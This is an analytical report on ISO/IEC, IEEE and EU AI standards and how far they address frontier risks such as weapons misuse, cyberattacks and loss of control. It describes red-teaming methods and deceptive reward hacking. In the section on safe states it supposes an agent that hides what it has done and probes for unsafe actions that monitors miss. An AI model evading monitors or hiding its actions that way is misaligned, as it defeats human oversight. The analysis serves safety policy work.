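ISO/IEC 23894 has an annex on objectives and another on risk sources, and both are informative, which means that they contain no requirements. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists the headings:

| Objectives | Risk sources |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Complexity of environment |
| AI expertise | Lack of transparency and explainability |
| Availability and quality of training and test data | Level of automation |
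| Environmental impact | Machine learning |
| Fairness | System hardware issues |
| Maintainability | System life cycle issues |
| Privacy | Technology readiness |
| Robustness | |
| Safety | |
| Security | |
| Transparency and explainability | |

None of the headings names any of the four kinds of frontier risk. Biological weapons would have to come under safety or security, and offensive cyber capability under security, but neither fits well. The security of an AI system usually means protecting it from attackers, while the frontier concern is that attackers will use it as a tool. A model can be well protected against theft and tampering and still write malicious software for a user.

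"Level of automation" is the heading closest to loss of control, because a system that acts with less supervision leaves people fewer chances to intervene. But it describes how a system operates, so a developer could rate its model as highly automated without asking whether the model might resist correction. Large-scale manipulation has no obvious heading, though transparency could be stretched to cover it.

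The headings are public but the explanations beneath them are not, so one of the explanations may mention misuse by third parties. The opening clauses suggest that the drafters focused on training data, explainability, bias, fairness and where people need to oversee automated decisions. The broadest list in those clauses includes privacy, fairness, free speech, jobs, the environment and human rights. It names safety and security only in general terms and does not mention weapons. ANSI's introduction to the standard lists autonomous weapons among the dangers of AI, but as part of ANSI's general account rather than the standard's contents.

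ISO/IEC 42001 has an informative annex with essentially the same objectives and risk sources. Its other main list, in Annex A, contains controls, which are measures a company can adopt to manage risk. They cover policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for users, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. These controls concern how an organisation works, and none of them limits a model's capabilities.

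The lists in both standards are open-ended, and ANSI introduces the headings with "including". Alder can add biological misuse as a risk source of its own, which neither text discourages, and Birch can leave it out.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to establish criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable AI risks, and to assess and treat its risks by a defined process. The company must also compare its chosen measures with the controls in Annex A. It can add controls that Annex A lacks, but must justify any Annex A controls it leaves out. An auditor can record a failure if the risk criteria do not exist or the staff ignore them.

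The standard also requires an impact assessment covering an AI system's consequences for individuals, groups and societies, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For biological risk, this is a considerable improvement on ISO 31000 because it covers harm to the public regardless of the company's objectives and draws attention to people who use the model for purposes its developer did not want. If Birch's assessment omitted biology, an auditor could reasonably ask why, given how much other developers have written about it.

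The auditor would have much less basis for challenging the answer. Birch could reply that it had considered biological misuse, run a trial with 200 people and found the result within its criteria. That would meet the requirement to have criteria and apply them. The auditor might question whether a limit of half is sensible, but the standard provides no alternative figure. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a certified company to follow the process but lets the company set the level of acceptable risk.

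ISO/IEC 42005 gives more detailed advice on carrying out the impact assessment, including for foreseeable applications of a system. Because it is only guidance, it cannot settle the dispute over Birch's limit either. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists new work on guidance for implementing ISO/IEC 42001, which might eventually narrow the range of acceptable answers.

### What a certificate attests

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, which audits its management system and issues a certificate for a stated scope. The company proposes the scope, which may be the whole organisation, one division or a few named services.

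Several developers of advanced models have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced a certificate covering a business assistant, a document-reading tool, a speech transcription tool, and Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Amazon and other companies. Anthropic announced accredited certification of its AI management system in January 2025. Microsoft obtained a certificate in 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into its office software. Other frontier developers may hold certificates too. Companies can widen or narrow the scope when they renew, so only the current certificate shows what is covered.

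A certificate's scope matters more for frontier risk than for most subjects. A certificate for an office assistant covers how a company builds and runs that product. The team that trains the underlying model and tests it for dangerous capabilities may work in a different part of the company, outside the audited system. A certificate for a cloud service that offers many companies' models may also provide little information about how those companies trained them.

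Within its scope, a certificate is evidence that an outside auditor examined the management system and found that it met the requirements. These include assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and impacts, and checking whether staff follow the procedures. Such a system is useful because many failures in safety-critical industries start when a warning doesn't reach anyone with the authority to act, and a working management system makes that less likely.

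The auditor examines a company's management system, not its models, so a certificate does not show that any model passed a test. It also does not show how strict the company's criteria are. Alder and Birch could both be certified, and a customer could not tell from their certificates that one had judged its model too dangerous to release without new safeguards while the other had released an equally capable model as it was. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certification bodies, which should make audits more uniform, but it cannot make the two companies' criteria agree, because auditors can hold a company only to what ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

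### The case for general process standards

Defenders of these standards would object that ISO/IEC 23894 is a general text and shouldn't be expected to mention pathogens. ISO/IEC JTC 1 describes SC 42's output as a platform of "foundational horizontal standards" on which more specialised communities can build. SC 42 now has more joint working groups with other committees than working groups of its own. The joint groups cover subjects including health, finance, language processing and functional safety, and one plans a risk management framework for healthcare AI software that isn't a medical device.

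General standards also go out of date more slowly than specific ones. BSI notes that ISO made very few technical changes when it revised ISO 31000 in 2018. ISO confirmed the standard without change in 2023, but has since marked it for revision. A numerical limit for biological assistance written in 2023 would have been based on models far weaker than today's. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that helps people use and develop AI standards, argues that organisations can rely fully on the generic principles, provided they also attend to the added complexity of AI. It considers the most useful part of ISO/IEC 23894 to be the annex that maps the risk process onto the AI life cycle.

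Medical devices show how the specialised layer can work. ISO 14971 applies risk management to them and is more demanding than ISO 31000 on several points. For example, a manufacturer can reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the devices could affect the occurrence of hazardous situations. An equivalent rule for frontier AI would stop a developer from assuming that a new model is as safe as the last one because the two are similar. ISO 14971 still lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable, though regulators and standards for particular devices supply many of the limits. In aviation, the numerical limit also comes from outside the general risk management process. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US regulator's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

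As an argument about how to organise standards, the defence gives a good reason to keep a biological threshold out of ISO 31000 and a reasonable one to keep it out of the main text of ISO/IEC 42001. But it depends on a specialised text existing elsewhere, and a company training a frontier model has far fewer such texts to draw on than a hospital buying a diagnostic tool. SC 42 could provide one by adding an annex to either AI standard or writing a separate document that refers to both.

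To bring Alder and Birch to the same decision, that text would have to name biological misuse as a hazard that developers of sufficiently capable models must assess. It would also have to specify whether to test the model with or without its safeguards and which comparison group to use. Most importantly, it would need a minimum criterion that companies could tighten but not loosen. The committee could leave the rest of the process unchanged.

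## ISO/IEC and IEEE standards for testing, generative AI and fail-safe design

A rule requiring Alder and Birch to test for biological misuse in the same way would probably belong in a technical standard rather than one on risk management. SC 42 and IEEE are writing technical documents on testing AI systems, handling the risks of generative AI, and making machines fail safely. Many of these are still drafts that only committee members can read, so proposals and scope statements are often the best public guide to their contents.

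### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

In October 2024, SC 42 turned its work on testing into a series called *Testing of AI*, numbered ISO/IEC 42119. Only Germany abstained from the decision, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). SC 42 writes the series jointly with SC 7, the ISO/IEC committee for software engineering.

Part 2, *Overview of testing AI systems*, which ISO/IEC published as a Technical Specification in November 2025, applies an existing family of software-testing standards to AI. Its method is risk-based, meaning that the tester first works out what could go wrong with a system, then picks tests that would reveal it. For instance, a bank that fears its fraud detector is out of date would check whether recent transactions still resemble the training data. The method gives a developer a reason to look for a test for biological misuse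 only if the developer has listed that misuse as a risk. The final draft has a clause on identifying risks and an annex with an example risk assessment, but none of its headings refers to a frontier hazard.

The final draft of Part 2 also defines an AI model as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge". Unlike the definition in the draft vocabulary amendment, this clearly covers a trained model that nobody has yet built into a product. But SC 42 now has two definitions of a basic term in texts it was drafting in the same year.

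Part 3 covers verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. Its methods include mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation. In June 2026 ISO's website listed ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025) as under publication, although ISO/IEC also have a further final draft dated 2026. Verification works best when the developer can write down what the system should do. Nobody has a complete specification for a general-purpose model, and it is harder still to specify everything the model should be unable to do.

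Part 7, *Red teaming*, is at an earlier stage. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The planned Technical Specification gives guidance on identifying risks and attack routes, running the exercise, and reporting the results. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025, and it was still at the same stage in August 2026. Because the scope extends to "all types of AI systems", from parking-ticket scanners to frontier models, the document is unlikely to include detailed instructions for testing whether a frontier model will provide nerve-agent recipes.

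ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists other parts as future work, including ones on an ontology for software testing, the capabilities of AI testing tools, and benchmarks for AI used in software testing. No title suggests a part on dangerous capabilities.

### Part 8 and tests of language models

Part 8 comes closest to the tests that frontier developers run. The final draft of Part 2, from May 2025, described it as a document on generative AI systems that take in text and produce text. SC 42's 2025 business plan has an outdated entry for Part 8, which lists it as "Testing ML systems with continuous learning" and places it at least five years away. The project had begun on 12 September 2025, ten days before ISO/IEC JTC 1 circulated the plan.

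The document's current ISO/IEC title is *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*. In June 2026 ISO/IEC listed it as an approved work item for which a working group had prepared a draft, and in July the German standards body DIN listed the project under the same title. The finished document will be a Technical Specification.

Singapore is the main public champion of Part 8. Two of its government agencies, IMDA and EnterpriseSG, announced the text at SC 42's April 2026 meeting there. Their announcement, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), describes it as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming. A benchmark scores a system against targets that the tester sets in advance, whereas red teamers change their approach as they learn what works.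 The editor is James Gealy of SaferAI, who co-wrote the comparison of safety frameworks and risk standards by Ziosi and colleagues. His AI Standards Hub profile, *James Gealy*, describes Part 8 as covering "advanced LLMs", though the official scope has no such limit.

Part 8 mostly covers how to run and report a test. The proposal lists hallucination, toxic content, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data as risks. It also says that red teaming can uncover "potential for misuse", which is the closest it comes to mentioning dangerous capabilities. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The drafters plan to set out the "key concerns" that an assessment should cover, so the working draft could include biological misuse, but the public scope does not require it.

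They also plan to leave out specific quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. Suppose a red team sends 100 prompts asking for help with a weapon and the system refuses every one. If those prompts are a fair sample of what attackers would try, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a system that fails 3% of the time would pass such a test about once in 20 attempts:

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

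To bring that upper limit down to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 refusals without a single failure:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

Both teams could truthfully report no failures. A reader could tell the results apart only if the reports included the number of prompts, which the planned guidance on documentation may well cover. Even 3,000 refusals would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, because real attackers build on what works instead of trying prompts at random.

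ISO/IEC also limit red teaming in Part 8 to prompt attacks, on the grounds that governments and companies mostly do it this way. The proposal excludes data poisoning (corrupting the training data), for example. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards is not a prompt attack either, but it is one of the more obvious ways to misuse a model whose weights anyone can download.

The focus on systems also makes it harder to measure what the underlying model can do. If a chatbot refuses a question about pathogens, the test shows that the safeguards held but gives little evidence of whether the model could answer without them. To measure that capability, testers usually need a version of the model without the safeguards. It is also unclear how far "text-to-text" includes agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. An agent may issue its commands as text, but testers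 need to know what happened as a result.

A common testing method would still be useful. According to the proposal, testing practice is fragmented and model developers are asking for standardisation. If Alder and Birch tested in the same way, a regulator could compare their results and separately set a limit, which would be of little use if each company measured something different. NIST, the US standards institute, has also drafted its own text on testing AI, which competes with Part 8.

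### IEEE's project on evaluating language models

IEEE has a parallel project, P3419, titled *Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation*. In 2024 IEEE listed it as active, meaning that the work had been authorised but no standard had been approved. The project also covers multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and it organises evaluation by capability, task and metric. A tester might choose reasoning as the capability, a set of mathematics problems as the task, and the share of correct answers as the metric.

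P3419 applies more directly to model developers than Part 8 does, because it covers foundation models and the algorithms for training and fine-tuning them. It also covers more than text. Its four guiding principles are "versatility, intelligence, efficiency, and safety", but the scope does not explain what safety includes. In a framework of this kind, a high capability score is normally a good result. Someone could use the same structure for a dangerous capability, with virology as the capability and troubleshooting a laboratory protocol as the task, but they would have to add that a high score calls for caution.

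### SC 42's project on generative AI risks

In April 2024 the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the Chinese member of ISO, proposed the project that lists the most frontier hazards, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, with an Alibaba employee as project leader. SAC argued that ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources for generative AI and that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for it. It also found no ISO standard that specifies who is responsible for dealing with each risk.

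The proposal and an outline from June 2024 name all four kinds of frontier risk alongside more familiar problems:

| Kind of risk | What the 2024 proposal and outline name |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Easier access to hazardous knowledge for people without specialised training |
| Offensive cyber capability | Cheap malware, hacking and phishing; finding weaknesses in systems and writing code to exploit them |
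| Loss of control | Wrongly specified goals; "uncontrollable model autonomy"; models that act differently when unsupervised |
| Harmful manipulation | False information at scale; incitement and deception; exploiting human weaknesses to gain trust |
| Other risks | Hallucination, unethical content, self-harm, addiction, bias, privacy leaks, copyright infringement, errors passed on to other software, prompt injection, data poisoning |

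The outline lists "no catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge" as a separate objective and describes it as new for generative AI. No heading in ISO/IEC 23894 is as specific.

The outline is also fairly specific about loss of control. It warns of "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model learns to behave one way under supervision and another way without it because this earns a higher reward. It lists training from human feedback, a common method that rewards a model for answers people approve of, as a new source of this risk. It also includes "auto-induced distributional shift", in which a model changes the inputs it will later receive. A news recommender could do this by making its readers' tastes more extreme and therefore easier to predict.

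The outline is much weaker on what to do about these hazards. It has headings for the consequences and likelihood of each risk, for treatment and for controls, but no text under them. Where it does state requirements, the wording would fail ISO/IEC's drafting rules. One sentence begins "Generated knowledge shall fully consider its influence on societal safety and stability", but knowledge cannot consider anything, so an auditor could not verify compliance. These faults are normal in an early outline, and the committee has had two years to fix them.

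The division of responsibility could matter more. The outline assigns malicious use to the company providing the AI system and to regulators, but not to the developer of the foundation model, on the grounds that malicious users are hard to manage at the model level and easier to manage at the service level. This is true of checking who a customer is or blocking an account. But a provider that rents a model cannot remove hazardous biology from the model's training data, and if the developer publishes the weights, there may be no provider at all. The outline does make foundation model developers responsible for risks from training algorithms and human feedback, so they answer for loss of control but not clearly for weapons or cyberattacks.

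The proposal became an approved project, ISO/IEC TS 25568. SAC had aimed for publication in January 2027, and the project was at the committee stage in June 2026. A joint working group on health informatics is checking whether it needs additions for healthcare. No later draft is public, so the catastrophic-threat objective may have been changed or removed. If it remains, TS 25568 would be the first SC 42 text to name all four hazards. A related project, ISO/IEC 25590, deals with the quality of generative AI's output and is less relevant.

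*Standardization Trends on Safety and Trustworthiness Technology for Advanced AI* (2024), a survey focused on SC 42, argues that more capable AI increases the need for work on catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control. It mentions the Chinese proposal in that context and calls for standards on guardrails, software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. Such measures would fit in the 2024 outline's clause on controls, which was empty.

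### Reporting AI incidents

SC 42 has also begun work on incident reporting. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists "reporting of AI incidents" among the committee's new areas in the 2025 business plan but gives no scope. The plan also mentions that SC 42 accepted a project proposed by the OECD. This may well be the incident reporting project, because the OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents.

The four questions about coverage cannot be answered until there is a scope. The definition of an incident will matter most. If it requires actual harm, a developer would have nothing to report when a model gives accurate weapons advice during a test, or tries to switch off its own monitoring and fails. These near misses are the useful cases for catastrophic risk, because people can learn from them before a catastrophe happens. Aviation regulators collect reports of near collisions for the same reason.

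In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 revised the scope of a separate project, ISO/IEC 24970, to common logging capabilities and an information model for recording events in AI systems. These logs can help investigators establish what an agent did and when, but the scope does not mention recording dangerous behaviour.

### Functional safety and the safe state

A different group of standards deals with AI in machinery. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protective equipment working correctly. For example, a factory robot may work behind a light curtain, a row of light beams across the entrance to its work area. If someone steps through the beams, a circuit cuts the power and the arm stops. The stopped arm is in a safe state, and the circuit that stops it performs a safety function.

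ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers three ways AI can be involved in functional safety. A camera with image recognition could replace the light curtain, so that AI performs the safety function. AI could instead steer the arm while the light curtain protects people. Or engineers could use AI to design the safety function.

Functional safety methods are poorly suited to machine learning, as ISO/IEC acknowledge. Engineers normally test equipment against a specification, but a trained model often has no specification that covers every situation. Tests cover only a fraction of the possible inputs. If the model keeps learning after approval, its behaviour diverges from what the engineers tested.

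Most of the remedies surround the AI with simpler, more predictable components. A supervision function can keep the system within fixed limits, for example by capping the arm's speed whatever the AI commands. A detector can flag unusual inputs and switch to a conventional controller. Engineers can also use several different components so that a single error doesn't determine the outcome. TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so it describes these remedies but doesn't require them.

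The planned TS 22440 series could turn some of them into requirements. SC 42 is writing it with the IEC subcommittee responsible for functional safety, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 planned a joint ballot with Europe's JTC 21. The plan is to publish the series within 36 months, then a second edition that may become an International Standard. The proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems*, keeps the same three uses of AI and adds general advice on how security threats can affect safety. It mentions unpredictable behaviour and "systemic failures" among the challenges, but is written for people who build safety-related systems.

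IEEE 7009, published in 2024, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so it can apply to software agents as well as machines. Its scope includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. It goes further than TR 5469 by including a way to grade that ability.

### Why a capable agent has no simple safe state

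The light curtain works because the engineers know what the safe state is and can reach it by cutting the power. The circuit is separate from the arm, and the arm cannot rewire it. Once the power is off, no process the arm started earlier is still running.

None of this is certain for a capable agent working across networks. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its cloud account to repair a failing website. The agent can start programs on other computers, create passwords and send instructions to contractors. If it begins to pursue something its operators did not intend, stopping the original program leaves those other programs, passwords and instructions in place. The operators must first find them, which the agent may have had reason to make difficult. The definition of a safe state for this agent would have to cover every system it had acted on.

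Fail-safe engineering also depends on how often equipment fails. Suppose a monitor misses one unsafe action in 1,000. Two monitors with independent faults would both miss the same action only once in a million. But an agent that keeps trying different unsafe actions has a good chance of getting one past a single monitor within 1,000 attempts:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If the agent can tell which attempt succeeded, it can use the same route again. A second monitor that is a copy of the first adds little protection, because both will probably miss the same action. TR 5469 discusses diversity between components and attacks through malicious inputs, but the attacker in those cases is outside the system. In the loss-of-control case, the system itself is looking for actions that the monitors miss.

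Another limit is the definition of harm, which ISO/IEC take from IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard. It covers physical injury, damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. An attack on a power grid could cause harm in this sense, but an agent manipulating an election would not.

Some functional safety ideas carry over to AI agents. A developer can run an agent on a computer with no internet connection, which resembles the fence around a robot, or use a simple program to block payments above a fixed amount. These measures work before the agent has spread. They require someone to decide in advance what the agent must never reach, which becomes harder as companies give agents more to do.

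### How the texts answer the four questions

The entries for unfinished texts below reflect their public scopes, proposals or outlines, which the committees can still change.

| Text | Status | Covers developers of general-purpose models? | Names a frontier hazard? | Threshold or test? | Action at a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, testing overview | Published 2025 | Yes | Not in its scope or headings | Methods for choosing tests | None in its scope |
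| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, verification and validation | Final stages | Yes | Not in its scope | Methods of analysis | None in its scope |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red teaming | Early draft | Yes | Not in its scope | Method of testing | None in its scope |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, text-to-text systems | Early draft | Yes, when they test a complete system | Only "potential for misuse" | Method of testing, without numbers | None in its proposal |
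| IEEE P3419, language models | Project in 2024 | Yes | Only "safety" in general | Tasks and metrics | None in its scope |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568, generative AI risks | Committee stage | Yes, but not clearly for misuse | All four, in the 2024 outline | None in the outline | None in the outline |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety | Published 2024 | Only for safety-related uses | Not in its scope or headings | Ways to derive acceptance criteria | Cannot require any |
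| ISO/IEC TS 22440-2, functional safety | In development | Only for safety-related uses | Not in its scope | Methods and techniques | None in its scope |
| IEEE 7009, fail-safe design | Published 2024 | If they build autonomous systems | Failure in general | Procedures for grading fail-safe ability | None tied to a dangerous capability |

Several committees have begun writing test methods, and one has named the hazards, but in separate projects. The proposal for Part 8 does list TS 25568 as a document that Part 8 should complement. The simplest way to create a frontier test would be for Part 8 to take its list of concerns from the 2024 outline, though someone would still have to set a limit.

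### Artificial general intelligence in IEEE and SC 42

IEEE took up the safety of highly capable AI long before these projects began. In December 2016 it published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a discussion document on the ethics of autonomous systems, with a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The contributors warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that developers may find it difficult to add safety later. The second version, published in 2017, also covered the subject, but the 2019 edition had no chapter on it.

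The numbered standards that grew out of the same initiative address other topics. IEEE 7001 covers transparency, IEEE 7002 data privacy and IEEE 7003 algorithmic bias. IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, is the closest to the 2016 chapter because it concerns systems that act by themselves. But the chapter was about systems whose behaviour becomes more dangerous as they become more capable, while a fail-safe standard treats the danger as a malfunction. A highly capable agent could pursue the wrong goal without malfunctioning.

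The only SC 42 roadmap entry on the subject is the computational group's AGI topic, which has a horizon of five years or more. The group's nearer-term plans cover performance measurement, efficient training and lightweight models, so the AGI topic may also concern computing rather than safety. The business plan gives only examples of roadmaps, with none from the working group on trustworthiness, where loss of control would fit better.

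If the computational group started a project in 2030 and used the 36 months the rules normally allow, the text would reach its final vote in about 2033. A separate preliminary work item on the safety of AI models could lead to something sooner.

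## European harmonised standards and general-purpose models

SC 42 largely chooses its own projects, but JTC 21's most important work starts with a request from the European Commission. The Commission has asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. No public request covers general-purpose models, which the AI Act regulates separately.

### How a standardisation request works

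A standardisation request is a formal decision in which the European Commission lists the subjects it wants standards on and the legal requirements they should support, and sets a deadline. CEN and CENELEC can decline it. If they accept, JTC 21 writes the drafts, interested parties comment through their national standards bodies during a public enquiry, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote before publication. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings to check that the drafts fit the law, but the Commission says its officials do not take part in the drafting.

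After publication, the Commission reviews the standard and cites it in the Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. A company that follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts the company's compliance has to disprove it. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, warn that a vague match weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

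### What M/593 and M/613 asked JTC 21 to write

The Commission adopted its first AI standardisation request, M/593, in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The Commission's 2021 proposal took a risk-based approach to AI systems, and the Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025). This is probably why M/593 left those models out.

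The Commission adopted M/613 on 23 June 2025, almost eleven months after the AI Act entered into force. By then the Act contained duties for general-purpose models. CEN-CENELEC call M/613 an amendment, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repeals the first request and replaces it. The Commission updated the request to match the final Act but decided to keep the scope of the standards the same.

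M/613 lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the legal requirements). Technical documentation has no standard of its own, so JTC 21 must cover it in the others, particularly the one on quality management.

The title limits the request to "high-risk AI-systems", and the annexes repeat the limit throughout. The standards must address risks that arise from the design and development of such systems "in view of their intended purpose". The request never mentions general-purpose AI models. Article 40 of the Act gives a presumption of conformity to high-risk systems and general-purpose models that follow harmonised standards, but the request's summary of that article covers only high-risk systems.

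*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, confirms that M/593 excluded the duties for general-purpose models. It adds that the standards should still work for high-risk systems that contain such models. JTC 21 therefore has to consider frontier models, but only as components of high-risk systems.

M/593 originally set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards. M/613 gives 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after its adoption, but JTC 21's presentation to member states, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives August 2026. The later date makes more sense, because M/613 allows two months just for updating the work programme.

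### Two routes to compliance under the AI Act

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 confirm this. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in products that EU safety law already regulates can also qualify. A program that ranks applicants with a small, old model is therefore high-risk, while a frontier chatbot for general questions usually is not. The Act regulates the model behind the chatbot according to its capabilities.

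Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and inform companies that build on them, among other duties. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Articles 53 and 55 allow a provider to show compliance by relying on a code of practice under Article 56 until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

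*An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55. It describes the Code as a bridge to eventual harmonised standards. Unlike compliance with a harmonised standard, however, following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. The difference may be small for now, because the Commission enforces the duties in these articles and has already judged the Code adequate. It would matter more if a developer had to defend its compliance in court.

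### Whether a standard for general-purpose models is coming

Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay". For high-risk systems, the requests must cover all the requirements. For general-purpose models, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (ai-act-law.eu) adds "as applicable", which arguably allows the Commission to wait. The article also requires the Commission to request work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but none of M/613's ten subjects covers that either.

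The latest direct report on the Commission's plans is *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 10 November 2025). Bertuzzi reported that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first. The delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

Later evidence is indirect but consistent with his report. In May 2026 the Commission's public guidance still described the standards under development as specific to high-risk systems. On 28 October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of how developers should divide responsibility for systemic risk under the Code. Commissioning such detailed advice would be odd if a standard were about to replace the Code.

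Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission intends to work with standards organisations on documentation, evaluation and risk management. This work may eventually lead to a standard for general-purpose models, but a European standard can become harmonised only if the Commission has formally requested it.

Even if a standard were requested promptly, a usable one would take years. The first AI Act standard took almost three years and five months from the M/593 request to its citation in the Official Journal. At that speed, a request in January 2027 would put the citation around June 2030, close to Bertuzzi's date. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of standard-setting that it expects to cut the average development time from six years to four, The Brussels Times reports in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.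 The Parliament and the Council still have to approve it.

The Commission has a reasonable case for waiting. M/613 requires harmonised standards to reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, which need not include research "still in an experimental stage". Many tests for dangerous capabilities are at that stage. If the Commission applied the same rule to general-purpose models now, JTC 21 might have to leave out the most relevant tests. Experience with the Code could show which tests are reliable enough for a standard. Until then, however, developers must comply without the protection of a presumption of conformity. Bertuzzi adds that advances in technology could also make the eventual standards less relevant.

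### Progress on the high-risk standards

JTC 21 fell so far behind that CEN and CENELEC intervened. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards adopted exceptional measures to deliver the main standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments.
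- A draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

The second change saves time but allows a standard to take effect with known problems. The speed and secrecy of the work have also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

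EN 18286, the standard on quality management, was the first to be completed. National bodies held a formal vote on it even though the new measures allowed them to skip one. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity has applied since 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it is the first harmonised standard cited for the AI Act and that the presumption covers only Article 17, on quality management.

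EN 18286 is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The Commission asked for a new standard because it considered the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 too different from those of the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act, though much of the work done to obtain the certificate may help the company follow EN 18286.

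The risk-management standard, prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft), is further behind. JTC 21 finalised a version in December 2025 and sent it, with a revised scope, to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry ran until the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The German consultation on DIN's bilingual edition, *AI Risk Management* (2026), lasted until 11 November.

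The draft also depends on an unfinished standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* records that it went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend or replace it if the remaining standards take much longer. Either step would give the Commission another chance to add general-purpose models.

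The EU also postponed the duties that the standards support. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates partly to leave time for the standards, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including employment | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

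The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 without any harmonised standard. The EU could still enforce them because developers had the Code of Practice to follow.

### How the draft risk-management standard understands risk

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, uses the product-safety meaning of risk, as Guide 51 does. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes risks to the organisation. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts when it can affect people in those ways. A company following the draft therefore could not dismiss a danger to the public as irrelevant to its business objectives, as it might under ISO 31000.

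This idea of harm is broad enough to cover catastrophic risk. A biological attack would harm people's health, and a cyberattack on a hospital could endanger its patients. Election manipulation, which the functional safety standards do not cover, could count as harm to fundamental rights. The draft is limited mainly because it assesses AI systems with an intended purpose.

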